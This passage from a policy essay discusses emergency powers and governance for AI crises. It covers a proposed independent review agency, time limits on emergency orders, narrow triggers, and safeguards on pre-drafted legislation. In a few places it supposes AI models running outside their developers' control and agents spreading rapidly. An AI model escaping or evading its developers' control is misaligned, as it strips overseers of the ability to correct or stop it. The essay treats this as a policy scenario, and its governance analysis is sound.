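The reply is that officials improvise when they have no suitable power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, uses the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as the example. Martijn Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent agency that would normally review advanced models for 30 days before release. If somebody reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would need independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Companies could go to court, and the response would depend on what the agency found:

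| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access and better logs |
| A dangerous ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, even though developers take months to test their own models, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from its earlier review. Money is a harder problem, since the existing federal testing centre has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

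Frazier and Rasser worry about different mistakes, and a well-written law could address both. But Rasser's proposal would add a carefully limited power while leaving the old ones in place, so an impatient official could still use those. To prevent this, Congress would have to state that AI orders could come only through the new process. Even that might not be enough. In 1978 Congress made a special court's approval the only lawful route for certain kinds of wiretapping, and after September 2001 the Bush administration secretly bypassed the court for years.

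### Limits on emergency powers

Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", in a chapter summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). The Cato Institute wants a declared national emergency to end after about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and to need a new vote every year. Orders under the main law on economic emergencies would end after 90 days without a vote. These limits would have stopped presidents from renewing the emergency of September 2001 without Congress.

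Time limits on emergency powers would not have affected the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which did not rest on a declared emergency. A short order can also do a lot of harm before any deadline arrives. Published reasons and a quick hearing before a judge would have helped Anthropic more, because Lutnick would have had to show his evidence while the order was still in force.

The trigger also has to be narrow. The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?* notes that officials can describe many problems, including COVID-19 and climate change, as either emergencies or ordinary problems. A president could claim "a serious risk from AI" on any day, so a better trigger would be "a model running outside its developer's control", which investigators could check. The Mises Institute recommends a further safeguard, proposed by Friedrich Hayek, that the people who declare an emergency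 should not be the ones who gain powers from it. For AI, an independent technical board might declare the emergency and a minister might then act.

Limits on emergency powers can also go too far. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, argues that state legislatures overcorrected after COVID-19 by stripping governors of powers that had developed over generations. A legislature that had to approve every step could not respond in time to AI agents spreading by the hour. It makes more sense to let officials act for a few days and then require a vote. Britain's yearly renewal of its 28-day detention limit worked roughly this way.

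### What would keep a ready proposal honest

The main objection to this preparation is that it favors whoever has a draft, whether or not the draft fits the disaster. The Justice Department's list of 2001 is the clearest example. AI companies also write drafts. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law in early June 2026, the same week as Trump's executive order and Sam Altman's meetings with congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The blueprint may contain good ideas, but OpenAI would be subject to the law it is proposing. Campaigners who want to halt AI have their own drafts and motives, and some would see almost any disaster as a reason to adopt their plan.

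People drafting AI bills could publish them well before any disaster and list the past incidents that each provision would have prevented. David Cavers applied a similar test to the drug bill he had helped to write. The July break-in is an easy first test for an AI bill, and a bill that only licenses public releases would not have prevented it.

Governments could also estimate the damage in advance. For years, federal officials have required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants them to require the same for the worst AI risks. The estimates would be rough, since AI has no comparable record of losses, but legislators could still compare the cost of a proposed rule with a damage estimate made calmly, before a disaster.

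Rules about who does the work would also help. Mengesha wants an independent panel with rotating members to write the scenarios. Rasser wants the new agency to have staggered terms, limits on moving to and from industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress rather than company fees.

A legislature could also respond in two parts, as New Zealand's did after Christchurch when it banned the weapons first and dealt with licensing later. After an AI disaster, it could pass a narrow measure against the immediate danger and wait for investigators before writing the rest. Lobbyists may outlast public attention, as Coffee found in financial reform, so the first law could specify what happens if the legislature never returns to the subject. A duty on companies, such as letting inspectors into their data centres, would stay in force until legislators replaced it. A power over citizens,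 such as reading what people ask a chatbot, would end on a fixed date, since the sunset clauses in the PATRIOT Act eventually forced legislators to decide whether to renew its powers.
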